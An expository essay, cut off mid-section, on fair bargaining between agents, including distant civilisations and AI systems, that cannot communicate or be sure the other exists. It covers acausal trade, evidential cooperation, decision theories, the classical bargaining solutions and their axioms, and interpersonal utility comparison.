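# Fair bargaining with counterparts that may not exist

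## What does it mean to bargain with an agent that may not exist?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how agents with different aims can divide what they gain by cooperating. Its modern form goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way, and assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed, without stating it, that each knows the other exists. A small literature, most of it written since 2017, drops this unstated assumption and studies how an agent should bargain when it can only assign a probability to its counterpart's existence and the two cannot communicate. The counterparts in this literature are mostly civilisations and AI systems in parts of the universe too far away for any signal to reach.

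### The pieces of a bargaining problem

An agent's *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. Its *expected utility* for a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In Nash's example, a coin toss decides whether a Mr Smith gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If the Buick is worth 10 to him and the Cadillac 20, the toss is worth 15. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying them all by three or adding seven to each leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

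*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two agents. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's aims or on Bob's, and each cares about what both of them do. Alice's utility is the number of units that go to her aims. Bob's utility has diminishing returns. Anyone who spends x units on his aims gives him a utility of √(2x), so two units from Alice give him 2, and two more from her add only 0.83.

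The *feasible set* contains every pair of expected utilities that Alice and Bob could bring about together. For example, it includes 11 for Alice with 4 for Bob, but not 15 for Alice with 10 for Bob, because they have only fifteen units between them. The *disagreement point* is what they get without a deal. Here each spends everything on their own aims, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

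Both can do better than disagreement if Alice spends 2 units on Bob and Bob spends 3 on Alice, which leaves her with 11 and him with 4. This outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other use of the fifteen units gives one of them more without giving the other less. But the outcome in which Alice spends 1.5 on Bob and Bob spends 3.5 on Alice, leaving her with 12 and him with 3.46, is also Pareto optimal and better for both than disagreement. Alice prefers this second deal and Bob prefers the first, so these two criteria don't determine which they should choose. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects an outcome for every feasible set and disagreement point. Nash's rule selects the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over disagreement.

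Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator makes. He also notes that a deal needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about the disagreement point alone. For example, when the European Union negotiates tariffs with a country that wants to join, either side can walk out, leaving the old tariff in place and the country outside the union.

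### Armstrong's rooms

Alice and Bob might never be able to meet. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong modelled this situation in 2017, in the opening post of a series called *Acausal trade*. In his model there are N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability p_i and wants to maximise a utility u_i. It acts only in its own room, where it may accept a lower u_i to raise another agent's u_j. The agents never interact and cannot be sure that the others exist. They may not know N or what the others want.

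Even in this simple form, whether a deal is worth making depends on how likely each party thinks it is that the other exists. In the deal where Alice gives 2 units and Bob gives 3, Alice loses her 2 units for certain and expects 3p back, where p is the probability she assigns to Bob existing. She comes out ahead only if p is above two thirds. By the same arithmetic, Bob needs to think that Alice exists with a probability above about 0.58. At even odds, both should refuse this deal, but a smaller exchange can still benefit both. If Alice gives half a unit and Bob gives one and a quarter, each expects slightly more than they would have alone.

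Armstrong simplifies the model by taking N to be finite. The real universe may be infinite, but nobody has a clear way of ranking outcomes made up of infinitely many disconnected pieces. He also ignores the difficulty of comparing one agent's utility with another's, and calls a deal fair when u_i and u_j rise by the same amount. Whether a deal meets that test depends on the units used for each agent's utility. In the deal that gives Alice 11 and Bob 4, she gains 1 and he gains 0.84, so she seems to have done a little better. If Bob's utility were measured in units half the size, he would gain 1.68, even though nothing about either of them had changed.

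Finally, Armstrong's model excludes deals struck before the agents exist. An agent that maximises u_i might have been one that maximises u_j, but in the model it owes u_j nothing for that reason. In a companion post, Armstrong (2017) compares such a deal to insurance against never existing, which isn't worth buying because any customer already exists. He acknowledges that this exclusion matters greatly. If the model allowed such deals, trade between rooms might become quite different, with every agent maximising one shared utility function.

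### Why deal with someone out of reach?

In ordinary trade, Bob delivers because Alice can otherwise withhold payment, take him to court, or tell her friends. She can do none of this when they are in separate rooms. Her choice doesn't affect how Bob spends his 5 units, so she seems to do best by keeping all 10 of hers. *Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents in this position, each acting on its prediction of what the other does.

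The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each runs on its own machine with the same input and chooses either to give itself 1 or to give its twin 3. Whatever its twin does, a program gets 1 more by giving to itself. If both therefore give to themselves, each gets 1, but if both give to their twins, each gets 3. Because identical deterministic programs produce the same output from the same input, both must make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each.

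Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends this to agents who are merely similar. It starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called the underlying reasoning superrationality. Twenty people, unable to communicate, each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Universal cooperation pays each of them $38, and universal defection pays each $5. If the players think enough alike, a player's own cooperation is evidence that the others cooperate too, though it doesn't cause them to.

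Oesterheld then adds a premise from physics, that the universe is probably vast enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. An agent might care only about reducing suffering and live in a world with little suffering left. It can advance its own aim by 1 unit, or build a society rich in art and science, which advances the aims of others by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things and of misery that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps. This is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. It requires agents who care about what happens beyond their own surroundings, because someone who cares only about their own room has nothing to gain from what Bob does in his.

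Treutlein treats evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as a special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on their similarity to each other instead of simulating each other in detail. He sees no principled distinction between ECL and trade by simulation, but expects the latter to be feasible only for superhuman AI.

Both ideas rest on contested theories of rational choice. The main opposing theory is causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with one's twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about the twin but doesn't help produce the result. In the example of the two programs, let q be the probability that the twin pays. Causal decision theory holds q fixed across my options, so paying the twin is worth 3q, paying myself is worth 3q + 1, and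 I should pay myself. Evidential decision theory lets q vary with my choice. If I pay the twin, q is 1 and I get 3; if I don't, q is 0 and I get 1, so I should pay the twin. Functional decision theory, a newer rival that treats my choice as fixing the output of every instance of the same procedure, also recommends paying the twin here.

Causal decision theory has substantial support among philosophers. Oesterheld, who rejects it, cites a survey of professional philosophers, reported by Bourget and Chalmers in 2014, in which about 30% took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and 20% took the other. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take the causal side. A causal decision theorist has reason to commit in advance to cooperating with copies that someone will make of it later. As Oesterheld observes, this reason does not extend to strangers in far-off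 regions who resemble it without having been copied from it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems even if they accept a rival to causal decision theory.

The dispute is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to trade. Armstrong's earlier *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) warns that cooperating with a causal decision theorist at a distance is foolish, because the theorist will not cooperate in return. Alice therefore has to consider both whether Bob exists and how he reasons.

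### Four doubts about Bob

Alice's uncertainty has at least four parts, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Her doubt about *existence* is whether anyone is in the other room. Her doubt about *values* is whether the occupant wants anything she can supply. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, think it nearly impossible for present-day humans to work out an alien civilisation's exact values, but they consider some broad guesses fairly safe, such as that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. Her doubt about *ability* is whether Bob has five units or a tenth of one, and whether he is competent enough to use them to benefit her.

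*Reliability* has an unusual meaning here, because Bob has promised nothing. Alice needs his choice to be tied to hers, so that if she cooperates, he does too. The agent she relies on need not be the one she helps. Nguyen and Aldred describe three agents who reason alike, but none of them can help its own benefactor. Each still has reason to help, because its helping is evidence that its benefactor helps too.

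Modest doubts about several points can together make a deal not worth taking. Suppose Alice is 90% confident on each of the four points, given the ones before it. Her overall chance of receiving Bob's 3 units is then 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66. This is just under the two thirds she needs, so she should turn the deal down.

Treutlein's model makes this sort of compression systematic. He describes each possible agent by its *type*, which covers its values and what it is in a position to do. An agent of type t assigns a probability p(t′ | t) to any other agent's being of type t′. With n agents in all, and on the assumption that each agent's utility is a plain sum of what everyone contributes to it, the expected utility for type t is

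EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′→t)

where u(t′→t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for one of type t, and the sum runs over all types. Existence and values both go into p(t′ | t). For reliability, Treutlein splits every type into cooperators and everyone else, and shows that the chance of meeting a cooperator simply multiplies the probability of the type. A single adjusted probability can therefore replace the two. Ability stays outside, in u(t′→t), but since it only ever appears multiplied by the probability, a counterpart who can do little and one who is unlikely to exist look the same from Alice's side.

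This simplification has drawbacks. The model takes the number of agents as known and leaves only their types uncertain, so it can represent an empty room only as a type with nothing to give. The step that absorbs reliability also preserves only the *relative* weights of the types. Relative weights are enough in a very large world, where an agent's own room hardly matters and its losses from a compromise are mostly what other agents of its type give up elsewhere. A uniform drop in reliability then reduces losses and gains alike. With only Alice and Bob, the same drop can prevent a deal.

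Combining the doubts into a single number also obscures how differently evidence about each one affects Alice's reasons to cooperate. Learning that Bob exists gives her more reason to cooperate, but learning what he has chosen may leave her with none. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker reads the players' cards in the twenty-person game and accurately tells each player what the others are going to do. Once a player knows this, her own choice no longer gives her evidence about theirs, and she is $5 better off defecting, even if everyone else has cooperated.

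### Where the probability goes

The compression also hides a question of fairness. Compare a Bob who certainly exists and can send Alice 1 unit with a Bob who exists with probability one third and can send her 3. She expects 1 unit from either, so they are interchangeable as suppliers, but perhaps not as claimants. A rule that weights agents by their probability of existing gives the certain Bob three times the weight of the other, while another rule could weight all possible agents equally.

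So a probability can affect both what each side expects to receive, as when Alice discounts Bob's 3 units, and how much weight the bargaining solution gives to each side's gain. In Treutlein's model, expected receipts depend on *posterior* probabilities, which an agent holds after taking into account that it exists and what it is. For the weights, he follows a 1972 proposal by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and uses *prior* probabilities, from before any agent has taken that into account.

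Discounts differ from weights because each agent can apply its own discounts, but all agents must use the same weights. Alice knows that she exists but is unsure whether Bob does, and Bob, if he exists, is equally unsure about Alice. Each can discount the other's contribution without contradiction. But Treutlein shows that agents reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. If Alice gives herself full weight and Bob a fraction, while Bob does the reverse, they will lose some of what they could have gained. They therefore have to settle on the same weights without communicating.

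## Which outcomes do the classical bargaining solutions pick, and why?

Any rule for dealing with a Bob who may not exist also has to work for a Bob who certainly does. Suppose Alice and Bob are in the same room, know each other's preferences, and have one cake to divide. If they can't agree, both get nothing. Alice's utility is her share of the cake, x. Bob's is √(1 − x), so a quarter of the cake gives him half as much utility as the whole, and he is indifferent between taking a quarter for certain and tossing a coin for all of it. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the European Union has Alice's utility function and the candidate country has Bob's.

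### Four ways to cut the cake

Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities that Alice and Bob get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one, which here is 0 for both. The product that the *Nash solution* maximises is then

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

For the cake, this product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x = 2/3. Alice's utility is then 0.667 and Bob's is 0.577. At this split, moving a little more cake from Bob to Alice raises her gain by the same percentage as it lowers his. The move would raise her gain by a larger percentage than it lowers his if her share were below 2/3, and by a smaller percentage if it were above.

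In the earlier example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Treutlein calculates that under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob and Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice. She ends up with 11.3 and he ends up with 3.85.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave axioms for a different rule, which Howard Raiffa had proposed in 1953. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most that Alice and Bob could each get from any deal that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the Pareto optimal outcome at which

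(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

The whole cake would give either of them a utility of 1, so the condition reduces to x = √(1 − x). Alice gets 0.618 of the cake, and each gets 61.8% of their largest possible gain.

The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai axiomatised in 1977, is the best outcome at which both gains are equal, so that u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂. It also gives Alice 0.618, but only because she and Bob have the same maximum. The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum u₁ + u₂, which gives Alice 0.75 because up to that point each crumb adds more to her utility than it takes from Bob's.

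If we measure Bob's utility in units half the size, it becomes 2√(1 − x). The Nash product doubles at every x, so it is still largest at 2/3. Bob's maximum utility also doubles, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at 0.618. But the egalitarian solution now gives Alice 0.828, because Bob needs less cake to match her gain. Maximizing the sum of utilities moves the split the other way and gives Bob the whole cake, because he now appears to gain more from every slice than Alice would.

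*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces this difference to two views of what utility numbers are. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat them as arbitrary labels for preferences, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as real quantities, such as willingness to pay, and therefore need a common scale for Alice's and Bob's gains.

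If Bob's utility were simply his share, all the rules except the utilitarian one would give him half the cake, and the utilitarian rule would be indifferent between all divisions. His diminishing returns therefore reduce his share under the Nash solution from a half to a third. Kıbrıs cites a general result from 1981 that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, an agent does better when the opponent becomes more averse to risk. Bob therefore has a reason to pretend he is indifferent to risk, because the Nash solution would give him half the cake if he is believed. Each agent does best by pretending to be as tolerant of risk as possible, whatever the other does, and when there is a single good to divide, these pretences lead to an equal split. The division therefore depends on Nash's assumption that the agents know each other's preferences.

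### The axioms

Each rule can look reasonable when applied to one cake, so the axiomatic method starts from conditions that a rule should satisfy in every bargaining problem and works out which rules meet them. Let S be the feasible set, d the disagreement point, F(S, d) the utilities that a rule picks, and Fᵢ(S, d) agent i's utility. Agents can always agree to choose between two deals by lottery, so the theory assumes that S is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

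- *Individual rationality*: nobody ends up worse off than without a deal. Fᵢ(S, d) ≥ dᵢ for every i.
- *Pareto optimality*: no y in S has yᵢ ≥ Fᵢ(S, d) for every i and yᵢ > Fᵢ(S, d) for some i.
- *Scale invariance*: a new zero or unit for anyone's utility changes the numbers but not the deal. If λ turns each uᵢ into kᵢuᵢ + mᵢ, with kᵢ > 0, then F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)).
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two agents leaves S and d as they were, then F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d).
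- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing deals that the rule didn't pick makes no difference. If T ⊆ S and F(S, d) is in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d).
- *Individual monotonicity*: an agent never loses when the feasible set grows without raising anyone else's maximum. If S ⊆ T and aⱼ is the same in both for every j ≠ i, then Fᵢ(T, d) ≥ Fᵢ(S, d).

For two agents, and problems in which a single outcome maximises the sum of utilities, the four rules compare as follows.

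| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | weakly | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |

Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and independence. If individual monotonicity replaces independence, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies all four. Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms also allow the weighted Nash solutions, which give some agents' gains more weight than others'.

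Kalai's axioms for the egalitarian solution drop scale invariance and keep only the requirement that the outcome not depend on where each agent's utility scale has its zero. This allowed him to require strong monotonicity, which means that no agent loses when the feasible set grows, however the agents' maximum utilities change. Pareto optimality also has to be weakened, so the solution never picks an outcome that both agents could improve on, but it may pick one where one agent could still gain without the other losing.

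The utilitarian solution does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. Maximising the sum only over deals that both agents would accept fixes this. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* gives axioms for this modified rule, including a condition on bargains that the agents reach in stages. Another axiom requires Pareto optimality only when all agents can get their maximum at once. If weak Pareto optimality replaces this axiom, the egalitarian solution becomes the only other rule that satisfies the axioms. The two rules therefore have almost the same axioms, even though they moved the cake in opposite directions when Bob's units changed.

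### How Nash's proof works

It is easy to check that the Nash solution satisfies Nash's four axioms. For example, doubling Bob's utility doubles the product at every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies all four. Let F be any rule that satisfies all four.

Scale invariance lets us choose units that put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the Nash outcome at (1, 1). For the cake, this means multiplying Alice's utilities by 1.5 and Bob's by √3.

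In these units, no feasible point lies above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Suppose some feasible point z did. Since S is convex, it contains the line segment from (1, 1) to z. A short step along this segment changes the two utilities by small amounts e₁ and e₂ with a positive sum. The product becomes 1 + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂. For a short enough step, e₁e₂ is smaller in size than e₁ + e₂, so the product is above 1. This is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product.

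We can draw a square that contains S, has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If every outcome in the square were available, Alice and Bob would be in identical positions. F would then have to pick a point on the diagonal, by symmetry, and on the line, by Pareto optimality, so it would pick (1, 1), where the two cross.

Finally, S lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence F must pick (1, 1) from S too. Undoing the change of units turns this point back into the Nash outcome.

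Kıbrıs proves Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem in a similar way, but starts from a smaller set rather than a larger one. We can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each agent's maximum is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, k, is then on the diagonal. The figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), k and (0, 1) is symmetric and lies inside S, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality picks k from it. Expanding this figure to S leaves both maxima at 1, so by monotonicity neither agent can lose. Neither can gain without the other losing, because k is Pareto optimal in S, so the rule must pick k from S too.

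### Are the unchosen deals irrelevant?

Nash defended independence by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain from a wide range of options. They should then be willing to agree not to pursue some of the other options. This leaves them with the narrower problem, and the original bargain should still be fair.

Suppose, however, that a doctor forbids Alice to eat more than two thirds of the cake, while Bob may still have all of it. The Nash solution still gives Alice two thirds, which is now the most she can get, while Bob gets 58% of his maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts her share from 0.618 to 0.48, which gives both of them 72% of their maximum. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised the axiom in 1957 for covering removals as one-sided as this one, and that Nash had already expressed misgivings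 in 1953. Thomson calls the axiom "contraction independence" to avoid prejudging whether the lost alternatives were irrelevant.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's own axiom implies that new options shouldn't make either party worse off if the most each could get stays the same. Suppose that Alice and Bob can reach the utilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8), or any lottery over these and no deal, which is worth (0, 0). Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions pick (8, 8). Now add a deal worth (10, 7). The Nash solution switches to it because it maximizes the product of the two utilities, and 10 × 7 is more than 8 × 8. Bob loses 1, although every old deal is still available and both maxima are still 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (8, 8).

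Bob has a reasonable complaint, but so would Alice if they stayed where they were, since the new deal would raise her gain by 25% and lower his by 12.5%. To refuse it, he has to argue that the most each of them could gain matters, even though neither would accept the deal that gives the other everything. Anyone who agrees with him will also want to cut Alice's share after the doctor's ban, while someone who considers such extreme deals irrelevant has little reason to want individual monotonicity. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that no rule meeting the other standard axioms can satisfy both individual monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

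Independence of irrelevant alternatives has a practical advantage for agents who can't observe each other. Because the feasible set is convex, Alice can tell whether a deal is the Nash solution by comparing it with nearby deals. To find the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she also has to know the best Bob could get, which may come from a deal far from any they would consider. Both rules require her to know the disagreement point.

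### When more people share the cake

Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to larger groups without relying on independence. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, and her utility, like Alice's, is her share of the cake. The Nash solution maximises the product of all three gains, which gives Alice and Carol 0.4 each and Bob 0.2. If Carol takes her 0.4 and leaves, Alice and Bob have 0.6 left to divide. The Nash solution to this smaller problem again gives Alice 0.4 and Bob 0.2, so neither has reason to reopen the deal.

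The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails this test. With three people, it gives Alice and Carol 0.414 each and Bob 0.172. If Carol leaves with her share and the rule is applied again to the remaining 0.586, Alice gets 0.362 and Bob gets 0.224. Bob can therefore object to the three-way deal using the same rule that produced it.

Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, calls the general condition *multilateral stability*. Let x be the outcome that a rule F picks for a whole group. For any subgroup P, let D be the set of utilities that P can reach while everyone else's utility stays at its level in x. With the disagreement point at zero, the rule must give the members of P the same utilities in D as they get in x, so F(D) = x_P. The members of P can only redivide what the others have left them. They can't withdraw their own resources from the larger deal, so multilateral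 stability doesn't guarantee that nobody will break away.

Lensberg proved in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and *anonymity*, a slightly stronger form of symmetry under which nobody's name affects the result. The theorem still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced by the much weaker requirement that a person with nobody to bargain with takes the best available outcome.

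To avoid the Nash solution, a critic who accepts the other axioms must therefore reject stability as well as independence. Stability is easier to defend, because it seems odd that a division could be fair to a group but unfair between two of its members by the same standard. But stability restricts how a rule treats Alice and Bob only if the same rule must also work when Carol is there. Treutlein, whose model has many agents, finds the condition "very appealing".

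William Thomson proposed a different condition, *population monotonicity*, in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983). It requires that no original member of the group be better off after a newcomer arrives than before, because everyone already present should contribute if supporting the newcomer requires sacrifices. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, extended to any number of agents, is the only one that satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity (a small change in the problem should not cause a jump in the outcome).

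When Carol wants cake for herself, both rules meet Thomson's condition, since Alice and Bob each give some up. Suppose instead that Carol only wants Alice to have as much cake as possible. The Nash solution now maximises x · x · √(1 − x), because Carol's gain equals Alice's. Alice's share rises from 0.667 to 0.8, so Carol's arrival benefits Alice and harms Bob. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Alice 0.618, the same share as without Carol.

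Under Thomson's condition, this counts against the Nash solution. Treutlein uses a similar case to argue against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because two agents with a shared aim get no more for it than one agent would. The drawback of ignoring numbers is that a million agents with the same values are treated as a single claimant, while counting them rewards an agent for making copies of itself. Alice also needs to know more about agents she can't see if she uses the Nash solution. She has to estimate how many agents hold each set of values, whereas for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution she only needs to know which sets of values are present.

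### Two other routes to the product

The axioms concern outcomes and leave out how anyone reaches them. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns to propose a division, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-offer. Suppose that after each refusal the talks collapse with probability q, and the cake spoils. Let x_A be the share that Alice asks for when she proposes, and x_B the share that Bob offers her when he does. In equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept:

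√(1 − x_A) = (1 − q)√(1 − x_B)

x_B = (1 − q)x_A

If q is 50%, Alice asks for 0.857 of the cake when she goes first and Bob offers her 0.429 when he does, so the order matters a lot. At 10% the figures are 0.701 and 0.631, and at 1% they are 0.670 and 0.663. As q shrinks, both approach two thirds, Alice's share in the Nash solution.

Multiplying the first of the two equations by x_A and using the second to replace (1 − q)x_A with x_B gives x_A√(1 − x_A) = x_B√(1 − x_B), so both proposals have the same product of gains. The product rises until x reaches two thirds and then falls, so two different proposals with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the peak. As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the proposals converge on each other and therefore on the peak.

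Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky established the general result in 1986. It shows that selfish bargainers can arrive at the Nash solution without caring about fairness or any axiom. But the equilibrium depends on the bargainers being able to refuse an offer and make another, which agents in separate rooms can't do. Treutlein hopes that a theory of bargaining without contact would give similar results, but acknowledges that the existing models all involve bargainers who interact.

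In *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019) instead interpret the product as the probability of a deal. A mediator may make one proposal, which Alice and Bob each accept or reject. The mediator doesn't know how much either will insist on, and can only estimate the probability p₁ that Alice accepts and the probability p₂ that Bob does. If the two decisions are independent, both accept with probability p₁ · p₂, so a mediator who wants the best chance of a deal maximises this product.

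Suppose the mediator thinks Alice will accept a share of x with probability x, and Bob will accept what is left with probability √(1 − x). These are the same functions as the earlier utilities. The best proposal again gives Alice two thirds, and succeeds with probability 0.385. More generally, Bastianello and LiCalzi show that the mediator's probabilities play the role of the agents' utilities, scaled so that no deal is 0 and an agent's best achievable deal is 1.

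On this reading, the proposal can also depend on information that the Nash solution leaves out. If Alice and Bob are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution splits a cake equally whether Bob values it at one euro or a thousand. A mediator might expect Bob to hold out for more when the stakes are higher, and adjust the proposal.

The chance that Alice and Bob both accept is the product of p₁ and p₂ only if their decisions are independent. If the decisions are as positively dependent as possible, so that Alice tends to be easy to please exactly when Bob is, the chance is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Maximising it gives the egalitarian solution on this 0-to-1 scale, with Alice at 0.618. If the decisions are as negatively dependent as possible, the chance is p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Maximising this gives the utilitarian solution on the same scale, with Alice at 0.75.

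These are probabilities that someone will agree given that they exist, so they don't show how to weight a Bob who may not exist. But they raise a difficulty for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which assumes that agents' choices are correlated. If the agents' standards for an acceptable deal are correlated too, this argument favours a division closer to equal gains than the one that maximises the Nash product.

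## Can gains to different agents be measured on one scale?

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions divide the cake differently when the units of Bob's utility change, so anyone who uses them has to say which units are right. Bob's utility function can't settle this, because its unit is arbitrary. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

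Yet people make such judgements all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. This is a comparison of gains. Favouring the worst-off members of society, as John Rawls proposed, would also require comparing how well off people are overall. Bargaining rules need at most the comparison of gains, because they measure each agent's utility relative to the disagreement point.

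A bargainer has three options. The first is to use a rule that doesn't compare gains between agents, such as the scale-invariant Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The second is to argue that one agent's gain really is larger than another's. The third is to adopt a common scale by convention, whether or not it measures anything real.

### Is there anything to compare?

Many economists have thought that gains to different agents can't be measured on one scale. Narens and Luce (1983) trace the arguments for this view to William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in two minds. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham's remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's.

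Harsanyi replies that people's tastes differ for reasons such as their genes, education and experience. Let R stand for all the characteristics that affect a person's tastes, and A for the resources they have. The laws of psychology then determine a single function V(A, R) that gives anyone's utility. Since V is the same function for Alice and Bob, its values for them are comparable. We know little about V and will often misjudge it, especially for people from a very different background, but Harsanyi points out that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admits that one kind of case may be hopeless. If some people claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that does not appeal to him, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

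Francis Edgeworth suggested a more measurable basis, the smallest change a person can notice. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* develops this into a rule that weights each person's utility by the inverse of that smallest change. If Alice can just notice a change of 0.01 on her scale and Bob a change of 0.05 on his, her utility gets five times the weight of his. This produces a common unit, but it favours whoever has finer perception, and it isn't obvious that a person who notices more steps between two outcomes cares more about the difference.

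Both proposals require facts about the agents' minds. Alice can draw on shared biology and years of acquaintance if the other agent is a friend. For a civilisation she will never observe, she would need a version of V that covers every kind of mind that might exist.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

A famous result seems at first to avoid the problem. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a formula for social welfare from conditions on rational preference. In the version that Treutlein uses, u\* is a compromise utility function that is meant to reflect the preferences of n agents. It has to respect unanimity: if every agent's expected utility is at least as high under plan α as under plan β, then u\*(α) ≥ u\*(β). It follows that, up to the choice of zero and unit,

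u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where no weight λᵢ is negative.

To see why, suppose two plans give every agent the same expected utility. The condition applies in both directions, so u\* must rank the plans equally. Therefore u\* depends only on the list of the agents' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two plans averages each agent's expected utility across the plans, and it also averages u\*, which is itself an expected utility. So u\* is a function of the list that preserves averages, and any such function is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant.

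The theorem doesn't determine the weights. For the cake that Alice and Bob divide, the compromise has to maximise λ₁x + λ₂√(1 − x), and the best x depends only on the ratio λ₂/λ₁. A ratio of 1 gives Alice three quarters of the cake, 1.15 gives her two thirds, and 1.41 gives her half. At 2 or above, Bob gets everything. Every division of the whole cake therefore maximises some weighted sum, so respect for unanimity excludes only plans that waste cake. Anyone who built a joint AI system to maximise such a sum would also need another way to choose the weights.

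Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units chosen for each agent. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights are objective or a matter of value judgement depends on how much we know about the individuals.

Oesterheld proposes that distant agents who cooperate should all adopt the weighted sum of their utility functions that would give each of them the same gains. This requires a way to tell when two agents' gains are equal, but he acknowledges that utility is hard to quantify in a way that allows comparison.

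### Shapley's weights

Lloyd Shapley derived weights for utilities from the bargaining problem itself. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969, Shapley (1967) observes that negotiators may compare utilities to maximise the total gain or to share it equitably. He accepts an outcome only if some set of weights makes it satisfy both aims. With the disagreement point at zero, the outcome must maximise λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ and satisfy λ₁u₁ = λ₂u₂.

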